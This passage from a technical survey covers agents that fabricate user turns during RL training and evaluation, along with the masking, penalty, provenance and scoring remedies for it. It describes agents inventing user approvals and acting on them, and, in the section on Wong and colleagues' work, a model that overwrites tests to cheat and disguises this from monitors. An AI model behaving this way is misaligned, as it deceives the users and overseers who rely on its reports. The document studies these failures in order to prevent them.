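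A shift of one token can cause harm. Suppose re-encoding merges two tokens of the agent's question in the booking dialogue, but the software keeps the old mask, with 1s at positions 11 to 19 and 26 to 31. The question and its end-of-turn token now occupy positions 11 to 18, and position 19 contains the marker that opens the user's turn. If the dialogue succeeds, the update teaches the policy to write a user marker as soon as it finishes its question. The mask also misses "Booked", which has moved to position 25.

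Rebuilding the mask after re-encoding would put the 1s back in the right places, but the tokens would still be wrong. The trainer would compute the probability of "travel" as one token, although the policy had sampled it as two, so the ratio in the objective would compare probabilities of different token sequences.

The most reliable solution is to save the original tokens. *ProRL Agent* (2026) passes token IDs through the whole training process and encodes only new messages, such as a tool's output. In *Miles v0.1*, the server stores the tokens it received and generated, with their log-probabilities, and overrides any token data that the agent's software supplies. For existing harnesses that were not built for training, *Polar* (2026) copies the policy's tokens from the inference server's responses, encodes the text between them separately, and records where each part came from.

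*Agent Lightning v1.0* also describes a simpler option: treating each call to the model as a separate training example. The prompt is context and the response is what the policy wrote, so the trainer doesn't have to join the turns together. However, in an eight-turn conversation, it would process the opening message eight times unless it merged the examples' shared beginnings.

#### A missing end-of-turn token

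The end-of-turn token is easy to leave out of the update by mistake. An inference server may remove it from the message it returns, and the template then adds it back. Software that compares the message with the final stream would attribute the token to the harness and give it a 0. As with the same mistake in fine-tuning, the agent would be trained to ask for the date but not to stop afterwards. If the agent kept writing in a successful rollout, the update would still reinforce the tokens it wrote when it should have stopped.

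Whether 0 is the correct mask value for the end-of-turn token depends on how the turn ended. If the policy generated the token, the mask should keep it. If a stop sequence or length limit halted the policy first, the harness added the token, and training on it would give the policy credit for stopping when it had not.

### Checking the mask

None of these faults necessarily causes an error message, so developers have to look for them. A short dialogue with a known answer makes this easier:

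| Check | Correct result in the booking dialogue | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Print the tokens with a mask of 1 | the agent's two messages and their end-of-turn tokens | a shifted mask, or harness text counted as the agent's |
| Compare the number of 1s with the number of tokens the server generated | 15 in both cases | merged, split or missing tokens |
| Count the end-of-turn tokens with a mask of 1 | 2 | a mask that leaves out the decision to stop |
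| Compare each token's log-probability in the server and the trainer | nearly the same for all 15 | changed tokens or changed context |
| Compute the loss's gradient with respect to the model's output scores at masked positions | exactly 0 | a term in the objective that ignores the mask |

Comparing log-probabilities is especially useful because developers can do it throughout training. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, sets the mask to 1 only for tokens the policy sampled, and tracks the average gap between the server's and the trainer's log-probabilities over those tokens. Before the weights change, the two programs should give nearly the same numbers, though small gaps are normal because they may do the arithmetic differently. A large gap suggests that they are not processing the same text.

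A single bad token can go unnoticed in the average gap. If one log-probability is off by 5 in a stream of 10,000 kept tokens, the average rises by only 0.0005. Recording the largest gap as well helps catch such errors, as does checking the tokens at the start and end of each turn, where shifts do the most damage.

Liu and colleagues also require every token to belong to exactly one category. This rule would work as an automatic check, because if a token counts as both action and observation, or as neither, the parser has made a mistake.

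These checks test whether the mask matches what the policy generated. A fabricated turn passes all of them because the policy did sample the words, the server recorded them, and the two sets of log-probabilities agree.

### When learning the other side's words helps

Masking discards information that could be useful. A good model of what users say should help an agent decide what to ask, and a good model of a terminal should help it choose commands. *Don't Mask the Environment* supports this objection, since its agents kept more variety in their commands after learning to predict the terminal's responses.

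But learning to predict those responses is different from leaving the mask out of reinforcement learning. A developer who wants the policy to learn from the user's words can add a separate prediction term with a fixed weight, λ:

$$J_{\text{total}} = J_{\text{masked}} + \lambda \sum_j n_j \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}), \qquad n_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the simulator wrote } y_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

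Because λ is always positive, the policy learns to predict both thanks and complaints, and its predictions should become more accurate. Leaving out the mask effectively replaces λ with the advantage, which is negative for failed conversations. This skews the policy's predictions toward the way users behave in successful conversations. Liu and colleagues mention a separate prediction term as a possible extension of their method, but they leave observations out of the loss in all their reported experiments.

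Xu and colleagues avoid the conflict by training two models. Their policy learns only from its own tokens. A separate *world model* learns to predict whether a proposed action will succeed, and the agent checks its prediction before acting. The combined system solved 93.3% of the tasks in I-PHYRE, a set of multi-step physics puzzles. A dialogue developer could likewise train a separate model of the user, so that the agent would have no direct training in writing the user's turns.

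Fan and colleagues go furthest in the other direction by training a model to write its own search results. This can work because a language model has already learned much of what a search engine would return. When they sampled 1,024 answers from Llama-3.1-8B for each question in one dataset, at least one answer was correct for 87.2% of the questions. But a user's travel date appears nowhere in the training data, so no amount of training will help the policy recall it.

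A model that wrote its own results could generally still use real ones. When Fan and colleagues replaced up to three of the model's results with real ones, average accuracy rose from 35.2% to 41.9% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 30.2% to 47.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. But accuracy fell from 43.1% to 35.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that some models come to depend on the kind of results they write themselves.

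The dependence appeared again when Fan and colleagues used *test-time reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer instead of a known correct one. On BrowseComp, a set of hard-to-research questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 6.2% with search results it generated itself and 4.1% with real ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that models trained this way rely too heavily on what they already know and adapt poorly to real search.

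Neither kind of training is an example of the fault, because *Don't Mask the Environment* uses real terminal output, and Fan and colleagues' training loop has no search engine for the model to interrupt.

### Masking by writer or by label

A *writer-based mask* keeps every token the policy generated, as in *T1*. A *label-based mask* keeps only the tokens that the transcript labels as the agent's, whoever generated them. The two masks keep the same tokens when every speaker writes only its own turns, but they differ when the policy writes the user's turn.

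*R-Search* (2025) shows why a developer might want to decide what to mask by who wrote it. Its agents read retrieved documents and then write down the relevant evidence. The mask excludes the documents but keeps the evidence, because the policy wrote it and can learn to select better facts. A mask that treated all factual material as search output would remove this part of the training.

For a fabricated turn, following the writer has a less welcome result. Suppose the harness fails to stop the policy after its question, and the policy writes the rest of the booking dialogue itself, including all the markers:

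| Text generated by the policy | Number of tokens | Writer-based mask | Label-based mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What date do you want to travel?" and end-of-turn token | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| user marker, "15 March.", end-of-turn token, agent marker | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| "Booked for 15 March." and end-of-turn token | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The writer-based mask keeps all 21 tokens, so the update reinforces or discourages them according to the rollout's score, even if that score is wrong. If a judge accepts the invented date and the rollout gets a positive advantage, the update makes the policy more likely to open a user turn and fill it in. If a database check reveals the wrong booking and the advantage is negative, the update makes this less likely.

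The label-based mask leaves out the six tokens in the middle, so the update doesn't directly reward or punish the policy for writing them. This limits the damage when the judge is fooled, but it also weakens the correction when the judge is accurate. When the advantage is negative, the update discourages the agent's sensible question and has no direct effect on the user marker that followed.

Masking also depends on recognisable labels. If the policy writes "User: 15 March" as ordinary text inside its own turn, the transcript labels those words as the agent's, and both masks keep them in the training update.

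The nearest measured comparison comes from Fan and colleagues, whose model writes its own search results between tags. Masking the text between the tags is label-based, and keeping it is writer-based. With GRPO and known correct answers, masking improved accuracy for both Llama models they tested. The researchers attribute this to longer and more detailed reasoning when the model does not also train on the results. With test-time reinforcement learning, three of the four models did better without the mask:

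| Model | Average accuracy, results masked | Average accuracy, results kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.9% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.5% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.3% | 48.4% |

Fan and colleagues say that keeping the results gave a slight advantage, but the advantage was 9.1 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, and the larger Llama model did better with the results masked, so neither mask was better in general. The experiments measured accuracy on a task where the researchers had asked for invented results, so they do not show which mask would reduce unwanted fabrication.

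Another of their experiments suggests that the invented text can still change during training when it is masked. They compared a model that wrote its own search results throughout training with one that received results from a frozen copy of the starting model. The mask covered the results in both cases. Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy was 21.9% with the frozen copy, compared with 35.2% when it wrote its own results, and training with the frozen copy collapsed after about 100 steps. One explanation is that the same weights write the results and the reasoning, so training on the reasoning also changed the results in ways that helped the model score well. A mismatch between the changing model and the frozen copy could also have contributed.

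The same could happen with fabricated user turns. Under a label-based mask, the invented "15 March." gets no direct credit, but the policy still gets credit for asking the question and for "Booked for 15 March." It can therefore learn to ask for a date, supply one itself and act on it.

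## Keeping the agent to its own turn

A loss mask determines which tokens count in the training update, but it cannot stop the policy from writing the user's turn. Other remedies can, by acting while the policy generates text, changing the reward for a rollout that contains a fabricated turn, or limiting what the harness accepts as coming from the user. A remedy can prevent harm in one conversation and still leave the policy just as likely to try to write the user's turn in the next, so developers also need to know how the remedy affects what the policy learns.

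### Halting generation

The most basic guard is to stop generation at the end-of-turn token. This never cuts off legitimate text, because the policy has already ended its turn, but it doesn't prevent fabricated turns, which begin where the policy failed to produce that token.

Stop sequences cover some of these cases. In LangChain, a popular library for building agents, the function *create_react_agent* builds an agent that writes an action and then receives the tool's result after the word "Observation:". By default, the function makes that word a stop sequence so that the model cannot invent the result. According to the documentation, developers may need to turn this off for models that do not support stop sequences, so the same agent code can lose this protection when the model changes.

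Training and deployment should use the same stopping rules. In Thinking Machines' training library, the same component builds the agent's prompt and supplies the stop sequences in both reinforcement learning and deployment. After each response, Thinking Machines' *tml renderers* returns the parsed message and a value showing how the turn ended. A trainer that saves this value can distinguish turns the policy ended from turns the harness cut short. Counting the turns that ended at a user label would be an easy way to measure early on how often the agent starts writing the user's turn.

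The strings are hard to choose because a short one like "User:" would also halt an agent that is legitimately explaining a chat log or drafting a dialogue. A longer, more specific string avoids this but misses variants. The report *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* describes invented messages in two formats, one with the editor's own tags and one with "Human:", so a list containing only one would have missed the other.

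### Forbidding role markers

The harness can also make it impossible for the policy to sample a role marker. At each step, it sets the probability of every token in a forbidden set *F* to zero and scales up the rest:

$$p'(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \in F \\[4pt] \dfrac{p(v)}{1 - \sum_{f \in F} p(f)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Forbidding a turn marker works well when the marker is a special token, which an agent never needs in an answer, but not when it is a plain-text label such as "User", because forbidding it would also block the word in ordinary sentences.

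Suppose the agent has just asked for a date, and the next token is the end-of-turn token with probability 0.6, a user marker with probability 0.3 and ordinary text with probability 0.1. Forbidding the user marker raises the probability of the end-of-turn token to 0.86 and that of ordinary text to 0.14. In most cases where the agent would have started writing the user's turn, it now stops correctly, but in some it continues in its own voice with text such as "The 15th, good."

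The trainer has to apply the same ban when it computes the policy's probabilities. Otherwise, the ratio ρ for the end-of-turn token in this example starts at 0.60 / 0.86 = 0.70 instead of 1. With a 20% clipping limit, the update then skips this token in a failed rollout, as if training had already lowered its probability far enough.

A model under a ban can still write user turns, an ability that *Beyond the Assistant Turn* measured. Running the same weights without the ban restores the original probabilities.

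### Cutting the false turn before scoring

If the policy has already written a false turn, the software can remove it before the judge reads the transcript. In attempt D of the York example, the agent booked 15 March without asking and then wrote "That's perfect, thanks" for the user. After the software removes those words, the judge sees a booking for a day the user didn't request and no sign that the user was pleased with it.

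The cut has to remove everything from the opening marker onwards. If the agent invents the reply "15 March" and then books a train for that date, removing only the reply would leave a booking based on it in the transcript. The cut also has to come before the harness carries out any action in the removed text, because deleting a tool call from the transcript does not cancel a ticket it has already booked.

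Developers should cut the list of tokens rather than the text, because re-encoding the cut text can introduce errors. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* also warns about these errors. A label may also begin in the middle of a token, such as one that combines a line break with "User". In that case, the judge can receive the text without the label, but the trainer must receive the whole token as the policy sampled it.

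### Scoring the four attempts again

In the earlier example, the judge accepted D as a success, so D received the same advantage as A, the only honest success. If the trainer detects the fabricated turn in D, it can give D a reward of 0, like any other failure, or −1, which is worse than an honest failure. It can also discard D and compute the advantages from the other three.

| Treatment of D | A | B | C | D | Total for A, B and C |
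|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as a success | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Scored 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Scored −1 | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | +1.41 |
| Discarded | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 | none | 0 |

The last column shows the net effect on the three attempts that waited for the user. Scoring D as 0 or −1 makes this effect positive, and discarding D leaves it at zero.

Scoring D 0 works in this group because A succeeded. If A had failed too, all four attempts would have scored 0 and the group would have given no training signal. Such groups are common on hard tasks, where an accepted fabrication would get the largest advantage. If D scored −1 in such a group, its advantage would be −1.73 and each honest failure's would be +0.58, so the policy would still learn that inventing the user's reply is worse than failing.

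A larger penalty is not necessarily better. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps D's advantage from falling below −1.73 in a group of four. If D scored −10, its advantage would be −1.72, while A would get +0.72 and B and C +0.50 each. The difference in advantage between booking the right train and the wrong one would shrink from 1.41 to 0.22, so the agent would learn little from that group except to avoid false turns.

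The trainer also has to discard D before computing the advantages. If it drops D afterward, the other attempts keep the values from the first row, so D's false reward still lowers the advantages of the attempts that waited, even though the update no longer includes D's words.

#### Why the opening token must stay in the update

The decision that training needs to change is a single token. After its booking, the policy could have produced an end-of-turn token and instead produced the marker that opened a user turn. Let *z* be the model's raw score for a possible token *v* at that point, *p* its probability, and *y* the token that the policy sampled. An update with advantage *A* changes the scores in proportion to

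$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v}\, A \log \pi(y) = A\,(\mathbb{1}[v = y] - p_v)$$

where the bracketed 1 equals 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others.

Suppose these are the only two choices, and the policy opens a user turn one time in a thousand. With D's advantage of −1.41, the update lowers the marker's score by 1.41 × 0.999, or about 1.41, and raises the end-of-turn token's score by the same amount. An honest attempt that stopped correctly and has an advantage of +1.41 moves the two scores in the same directions, but by only 1.41 × 0.001, or about 0.0014, because the policy already gave stopping a probability of 0.999. Honest failures that stopped correctly move the scores the other way. Nearly all the training signal against the marker therefore comes from the rare attempts that contain it.

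That information is lost if the software cuts the marker out of the trainer's copy, or if a stop sequence removes the label and the real simulator takes over. For example, suppose the agent asks for a date and starts a user turn, and the harness halts it. The simulator replies "14 March", the agent books the right train, and the rollout earns a reward of 1. Nothing in the update discourages the false start, so the policy will repeat it, and in a harness without that stop sequence it will go on to write the user's reply.

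The marker should be kept and given its own negative advantage. If it shared the rollout's positive advantage, the policy would learn to end turns with "User:". One way to do this is to split the rollout into two training examples. The first ends at the marker, which gets a fixed penalty. The second is the repaired conversation, where the harness adds the missing end-of-turn token with a mask of 0 and the agent's other tokens get their usual advantage. The invented words after the marker can be left out, since the policy would not write them if it had stopped. This design follows from the update rule, but it still needs to be tested in an experiment.

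Discarding the whole rollout has the same drawback as cutting out the marker. It prevents the false success from doing harm, but in reinforcement learning the advantages of the remaining attempts cancel out, so the model learns little about stopping. Discarding works better in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates every remaining example and every agent turn in those examples ends correctly.

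### Penalties in use

The clearest published rule of this kind concerns invented search results. In *SimpleDeepSearcher*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer questions by searching the web. They instruct the model in its prompt not to write the search-result tags itself. In their reinforcement-learning experiment, they also subtract 2 from the reward if the response contains "self-retrieved content", which they define as content the model made up instead of retrieving from an external source. The rest of the reward measures word overlap with the correct answer and runs from 0 to 1, so a perfect answer based on invented results earns −1, the same as D in the third row of the table.

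The same deduction applies to several other faults, including gibberish and more than five uses of expressions such as "Wait" or "Hmm". The paper doesn't report how often the model invented results before or after training, so the deduction's effect on that fault is unknown. The agent performed worse overall. Its score on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, fell from 39.3 to 29.4, and its responses became much shorter. Sun and colleagues suggest that this kind of training mainly prompts a model to search, which helps little if the model already searches well.

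They had more success with *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. They built about 875 pairs, each with one response that passed their checks on formatting and reasoning and one that failed. Three of four scores rose slightly, and the fourth fell by 0.3 points. The method would suit fabricated turns well, because a developer could make pairs that are identical up to the agent's question, where the preferred response would end and the rejected one would go on to answer for the user.

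*Agent World Model* (2026) treats malformed tool calls more strictly. Any violation of the required format ends the rollout immediately with a negative reward, partly to save computation. If a developer counted a user marker as a violation, the rollout would end at the marker, and the marker would receive the penalty. In basic GRPO, the agent's sensible earlier turns would receive it too. Phan and colleagues assign an advantage to each agent turn, and a trainer built that way could confine the penalty to the turn that contains the marker.

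### Inventions without a label

All of these remedies need a way to detect fabricated turns. A string search can easily find a special marker in the policy's output, and a plain-text label almost as easily, but it misses cases where the agent answers its own question in ordinary prose ("The 15th, good. Booked."). Penalising only labelled fabrications may even make unlabelled ones more common, since they earn the same reward without the penalty.

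A second language model can read the response and judge whether the agent answered its own question. It does not need to be perfect. Suppose it catches a share *r* of fabricated turns, each of which then scores −*c*, while the ones it misses score 1. If honest attempts succeed with probability *s*, fabrication stops paying when

$$r > \frac{1 - s}{1 + c}$$

With an honest success rate of 25%, the detector has to catch more than 75% of fabricated turns if those it catches score 0, but only more than 37.5% if they score −1.

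False alarms are a bigger problem, because fabricated turns are rare. If 1% of 512 rollouts contain one, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the other rollouts, it will correctly flag about five rollouts and wrongly flag about 25. Five out of six penalties would then fall on agents that had fabricated nothing. The detector is most likely to wrongly flag agents that repeat the user's words to confirm them ("You said 14 March, so I'll book that"), so training would discourage a useful habit.

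The detector's accuracy can also fall once training begins. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding problems that it could cheat on by overwriting the tests. They penalised cheating using either a language-model judge that read the answers or a probe that read the Qwen model's internal states. In most runs, the Qwen model learned to cheat anyway. Against the language-model judge, it increasingly surrounded its cheating with explanations and reassuring printed messages. Simulated detectors that made random mistakes did better than real ones of similar or higher accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern to exploit. Among language-model judges with similar accuracy before training, the more capable ones held up better during it.

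They also compared penalizing flagged rollouts with dropping them. Strong penalties suppressed cheating more but created more pressure to evade the detector. With probes, dropping rollouts stopped the policy from learning to disguise its internal states, although it could still find kinds of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping rollouts had no advantage with language-model judges. These experiments did not involve fabricated turns, but training against a detector for unlabelled inventions would create the same pressure to evade it. An agent could learn to write "as we agreed, the 15th" if the judge did not flag that wording.

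Developers can do part of the check for fabricated turns without judging style, because the harness records which process wrote each message. Wong and colleagues' detectors lacked this information. Before the agent books a date, for example, the software can look for that date in the simulator's messages. In the York example, "15 March" appears nowhere in them, so the check catches the invention whether or not it has a label. The check would wrongly flag an agent that correctly worked out the date from "a week on Friday". It would also miss inventions that lead to no action, such as invented thanks from the user. A judge is still useful for these cases, but the check leaves it fewer cases to decide overall.

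### Asking through a separate call

Another approach takes the user's replies out of the ordinary dialogue. The agent has to call a tool to ask a question, and only the harness can return an answer. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to test whether agents notice missing information. It removes details from long tasks and gives the agent a tool called *ask_user*. A separate server runs the tool, using a language model that knows the missing details. The model answers questions about those details and tells the agent to use its best judgement on everything else.

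On one of the three benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task in at least one of three attempts when it had full instructions. With two details removed, it solved 38.7%. Letting it ask for them raised this by 41.9 percentage points. Agents could not reliably guess the missing details, so a harness that accepted invented answers would have lost most of that gain. GPT-5.2 asked too often and the Gemini models too rarely.

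With this design, text such as "User: yes" in the agent's message doesn't count as an answer, because the harness only accepts answers returned by the call. Likewise, an approval step can refuse to run a payment until the tool has returned a "yes" for it. But the agent can still skip the question and guess. It can also write the tool's result itself, as Gurram's agents did when nothing halted them after a call. A separate call therefore changes the problem from invented user turns to invented tool results, which are easier to catch because every real result has a matching call in the harness.

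The harness also has to make sure that the answer came from the user. Claude Code's version of this tool, AskUserQuestion, has an auto-continue feature that, judging by its name, lets the agent carry on when nobody answers. Its default behaviour changed in July 2026, and Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) advised people with unattended workflows to check the effect. A timeout should return "no answer" so that the agent cannot mistake silence for consent. Other software can also change the answer. According to Anthropic (2026), until November 9, a script that ran after the tool could replace the user's answer in the company's Cowork cloud sessions before Claude read it, but Claude now reads the original.

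### Provenance records

In deployment there is no simulator and usually no training update, so the developer's main task is to keep the agent from acting on words the user never wrote. The developer can keep a *provenance record*, a log outside the model's text of which process produced each message. When the agent writes that the user approved something, the harness checks the log instead of the conversation.

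Basu proposes a detailed version of this, using signed tool receipts. Each receipt contains an ID, the tool's name, the time, and *hashes* (short codes that change if the data changes) of the input and output. The software that runs the tools also stores facts from the output, such as the number of emails a search returned, and compares them with the model's reply to the user.

Basu tested this on 1,800 scenarios, 1,200 of which contained an error inserted by a program. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts, and it added less than 15 milliseconds to each response. Looking up a nonexistent receipt should always fail, so the misses presumably come from the harder step of identifying which claims refer to a tool. The system prompts the model to label its own claims, and compliance ranged from about 85% for open-weight models to 92%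 for Claude. The inserted errors may also be easier to catch than those models make themselves.

The published receipt format has a small gap. Basu says changing the recorded number of results would invalidate the signature, but the signature formula does not include that number. The formula does include the hash of the full output, so a careful checker could recount the results.

The same idea works for users' messages. The harness could store each message's ID, the channel it arrived through, a hash of its text and the time. An approval should also name the action that it approves. Otherwise, an agent could reuse a real "yes" to one question as the answer to another, and the log would still contain a yes from the user. An ordinary database is enough if the agent can't write to it, but a signature is useful if the record passes through files that the agent can edit.

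This kind of record has to be more precise than the user label. Since November 4, 2026, text that an add-on attaches to a Claude Code prompt has stayed in the user's turn instead of being sent as a system message, so a person may not have typed everything there.

#### Changes to Claude Code

Claude Code has an example of a rule that the harness enforces rather than leaving it to the model to follow. In June 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug that made the program treat messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other software) as keyboard input. The program now classifies them as task notifications, and they can no longer approve a pending action in auto mode, where the agent can do much of its work without asking permission. The rule depends on the channel a message came through, so it holds regardless of the message's content or how the model interprets it.

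The next change dealt with approvals that the model writes itself, which users had been reporting since January. When a background task finishes, Claude Code adds a notification to the conversation and the model continues, although nobody has typed anything. If the agent asked a question earlier, it may then act as if the user had answered. Since version 2.1.205, the notification has included a statement that no human input has occurred. Anthropic's release note lists the purpose as "preventing fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on". Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.204 to v2.1.205 Major Updates* (2026) covered the change on July 9. In auto mode, the same version also blocks the agent from tampering with its transcript files, which protects the evidence needed to investigate such cases.

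The notice is easy to add, and it puts the correct information where the model is most likely to need it. But it works only if the model acts on it. Ye and colleagues found that models rely partly on how text sounds, so a notice may not always outweigh an invented "Yes, go ahead" in a user's style. The release note doesn't include figures for how often the fault occurred before or after the change. The notice also appears only in background notifications, so it would not help with an agent that asks a question and answers it in the same response. For actions that are hard to undo, a check in the harness is safer.

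### Combining the remedies

In training, it is sensible to halt the policy at the first sign of a user turn, keep the token that opens that turn in the update with a moderate penalty, and, wherever possible, base the reward on what the agent did. A developer should then test the trained policy without the stop sequences, because stop sequences that work perfectly can hide the fact that the policy still depends on them. In deployment, the harness should accept the user's answers and approvals only through a channel that the model cannot write to.

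| Remedy | What it blocks | What it teaches the policy | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting at the end-of-turn token | any text after the policy ends its turn | nothing by itself, but training can reinforce the token | turns that the policy does not end |
| Stop sequences | false turns that open with a listed string | nothing if the software drops the string; the wrong lesson if the string shares a positive advantage | other labels and unlabelled inventions |
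| Forbidding role markers | false turns that open with a special token | nothing about avoiding the marker | plain-text labels and unlabelled inventions |
| Cutting the output before scoring | invented evidence that would reach the judge | nothing about the marker, unless the trainer keeps it and penalises it | unlabelled inventions and actions already carried out |
| Scoring the rollout 0 | reward for a false success | that fabrication is as bad as failure | groups in which every attempt scores 0 |
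| Scoring the rollout below 0 | reward for a false success | that fabrication is worse than failure | whatever the detector misses; a very large penalty also drowns out the task |
| Discarding the rollout | the false success, if the trainer drops it before computing advantages | little in reinforcement learning, more in fine-tuning | the habit itself |
| Asking through a separate call | ordinary text that passes for the user's answer | to ask through the tool, if asking leads to reward | guesses made without asking, invented results and automatic answers |
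| Provenance records | actions based on approvals that the user never gave | nothing, unless the trainer also uses them for scoring | false claims that lead to no action, and real approvals reused for another action |
| Notices that no human has replied | some invented approvals, if the model heeds the notice | nothing | inventions within a single response |

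## How fabricated turns distort evaluation

A developer who applies these remedies needs a test to show whether they worked, and a fabricated turn can corrupt the test as well.

A dialogue score estimates how often an agent succeeds with the users it will meet, and the simulator stands in for those users. When the policy writes the user's reply, the dialogue instead measures how well the agent does with a user of its own invention. If a share *f* of the dialogues contain fabricated turns, the reported score is a mixture:

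$$S_{\text{reported}} = (1-f)\,S_{\text{real}} + f\,S_{\text{fabricated}}$$

One reason the second term can be high is that the judge treats the invented reply as evidence. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with simulated users who each had a private list of needs. It instructs the judge not to treat a user's praise as proof of satisfaction, which guards against invented thanks. But the judge scores only the needs the user has expressed, then averages the scores. An agent that met one of two expressed needs would get 50 out of 100. If it also wrote a user request that matched a third need on the list, and then fulfilled it, a judge that accepted the request as the user's would give it 67.

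The number of turns also becomes unreliable. An agent that asks for a date, answers itself and books looks faster than one that waits for the user. Inventing extra turns can also raise an agent's score. In Deng and colleagues' finance tasks, users with a persona kept talking for longer than neutral users, and the agents scored 1.9 points higher with them on average, mainly because some criteria were met if any reply covered them. An agent that wrote its own follow-up questions could gain points the same way.

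A fabricated user turn can add information to the transcript that the agent never obtained. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses search questions with missing or misleading details, for which a simulated user releases a clue only when the agent asks, and measures asking separately from accuracy. Qwen3.6-Max asked an average of 0.07 times per question and got 12.3% right, while the most accurate model asked 0.84 times and got 43.1% right. If an agent invented the clue, the transcript would show a question and an answer although the simulator had released nothing. Comparing the clues in the transcript with those the simulator released would reveal the fabrication.

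### Judging the transcript or the final state

Anthropic distinguishes a test's transcript, the full record of what happened, from its outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation. Salesforce likewise argues, for its benchmark CRMAgentBench, that the way to find out whether a refund went through is to check the billing system. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that also compares the final database with the expected one.

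Invented thanks don't affect a state check, but the check also doesn't measure how the agent reached the result. In one of Deng and colleagues' travel tasks, Gemini 3.7 recorded a rental car that the user had asked to keep provisional. It received full credit for the task and none for the user's needs. Kimi K3 asked for confirmation first and received full credit for both. If Kimi K3 had written the user's confirmation itself, the final state would have been the same.

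A state check can also reward a lucky guess. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) adapted τ-bench for Japanese in *J-tau* and found that about 10% of its airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the user's instructions did not say which of several payment cards to use, so the agent passed only if it happened to pick the card in the reference solution. An agent that invented a user turn saying "use the Visa" would pass as often as one that made any other guess.

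The design of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes a state check more sensitive to fabricated turns. In its telecom tasks, the simulated user has a mock phone and tools that only the user can operate. If the agent asks the user to turn off airplane mode and then writes "Done" in the user's place, the phone stays in airplane mode and the task fails.

| Event | Judge that reads the transcript | Check of the final state |
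|---|---|---|
| Invented thanks after a wrong booking | may accept it | catches the wrong booking |
| Invented date that happens to be right | may accept it | accepts it |
| Invented consent to the right action | may accept it | accepts it |
| Invented report that the user changed a setting | may accept it | catches it if the state includes the user's device |
| Wrong information given to the user | can catch it | misses it if nothing in the database changes |

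Analysing both transcripts and success rates works better than using either alone. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does both, partly because a software bug can make a capable agent fail. An agent can also pass for the wrong reason, and a success rate alone reveals neither problem.

### Three scores from the same 200 dialogues

Suppose an agent completes 200 test dialogues and a judge accepts 120 of them as successes. A later check finds fabricated turns in 30 dialogues, 24 of which the judge had accepted. That leaves 96 successes among the 170 dialogues without fabricated turns.

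| Treatment of the 30 dialogues | Calculation | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as judged | 120 / 200 | 60% | How often does the judge accept the result? |
| Count them as failures | 96 / 200 | 48% | How often does the agent succeed without writing the user's turn? |
| Exclude them | 96 / 170 | 56.5% | How often does it succeed in the dialogues where it leaves the user's turn alone? |

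The judge accepted 80% of the dialogues with fabricated turns and 56.5% of the others. This gap suggests that fabricating turns helped dialogues pass, although the agent might also have fabricated more often on easy tasks.

For an agent that a company is about to deploy, 48% is the best headline figure, because fabrication is part of how the agent behaves. The 56.5% figure estimates how the agent would do after a repair only if the 30 excluded tasks were as hard as the rest. If the agent invented replies when it was stuck, excluding those dialogues removes hard tasks and makes the score too high. Running the 30 tasks again in a harness that makes the agent wait for real replies from the simulator gives a better estimate. If 12 of them succeeded, the score would be 108 / 200, or 54%.

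The choice can change a ranking. If this agent's score is 60% or 56.5%, it ranks above a rival that never fabricates and succeeds 55% of the time. If its score is 48%, it ranks below that rival.

Yano and colleagues found a severe case of the exclusion problem in τ-bench. Its software treated empty responses and malformed tool calls as infrastructure errors, retried them, and excluded trials in which they persisted. The small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on the airline tasks under this rule and 28.7% when such trials counted as failures. Their corrected rule, which also suits fabricated turns, counts a trial as a failure if the agent produced the faulty output and discards it if the simulator did.

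### How a test harness can hide the fault

The same model can pass a test in one harness and write the user's turn in another. In the Hugging Face thread *Intermittent nonsensical output*, a user asked Microsoft's phi-4 for the capital of France. The model answered correctly, then wrote a user turn containing a physics problem in Hindi. Adding a second token to the list of stop tokens seemed to fix this. A test with the longer list would have recorded a normal answer.

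astcan, in *eos/eom token issue, or possibly chat template?*, reports a similar contrast with a modified version of GLM-4.6. With one launch setting, the model stopped after its answer but left an end marker visible. With another, it went on to write a user response and a second assistant response. These are individual reports, but the comparison is informative because only the software settings changed.

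A developer should look at the sampled tokens before blaming the model for fabricated turns. If adding an end token to the stop list prevents them, the model was probably producing that token and the harness wasn't stopping on it. If the model opens a user turn without producing any end token, it has failed to stop, and a stop sequence that catches the user marker only hides that failure.

In the 200-dialogue example, a harness that stopped the agent at every user marker might record no fabricated turns, even though the agent began one in 30 of the dialogues. A test report should therefore give the stop settings and how many times the harness stopped the agent this way.

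### When the simulator makes the mistake

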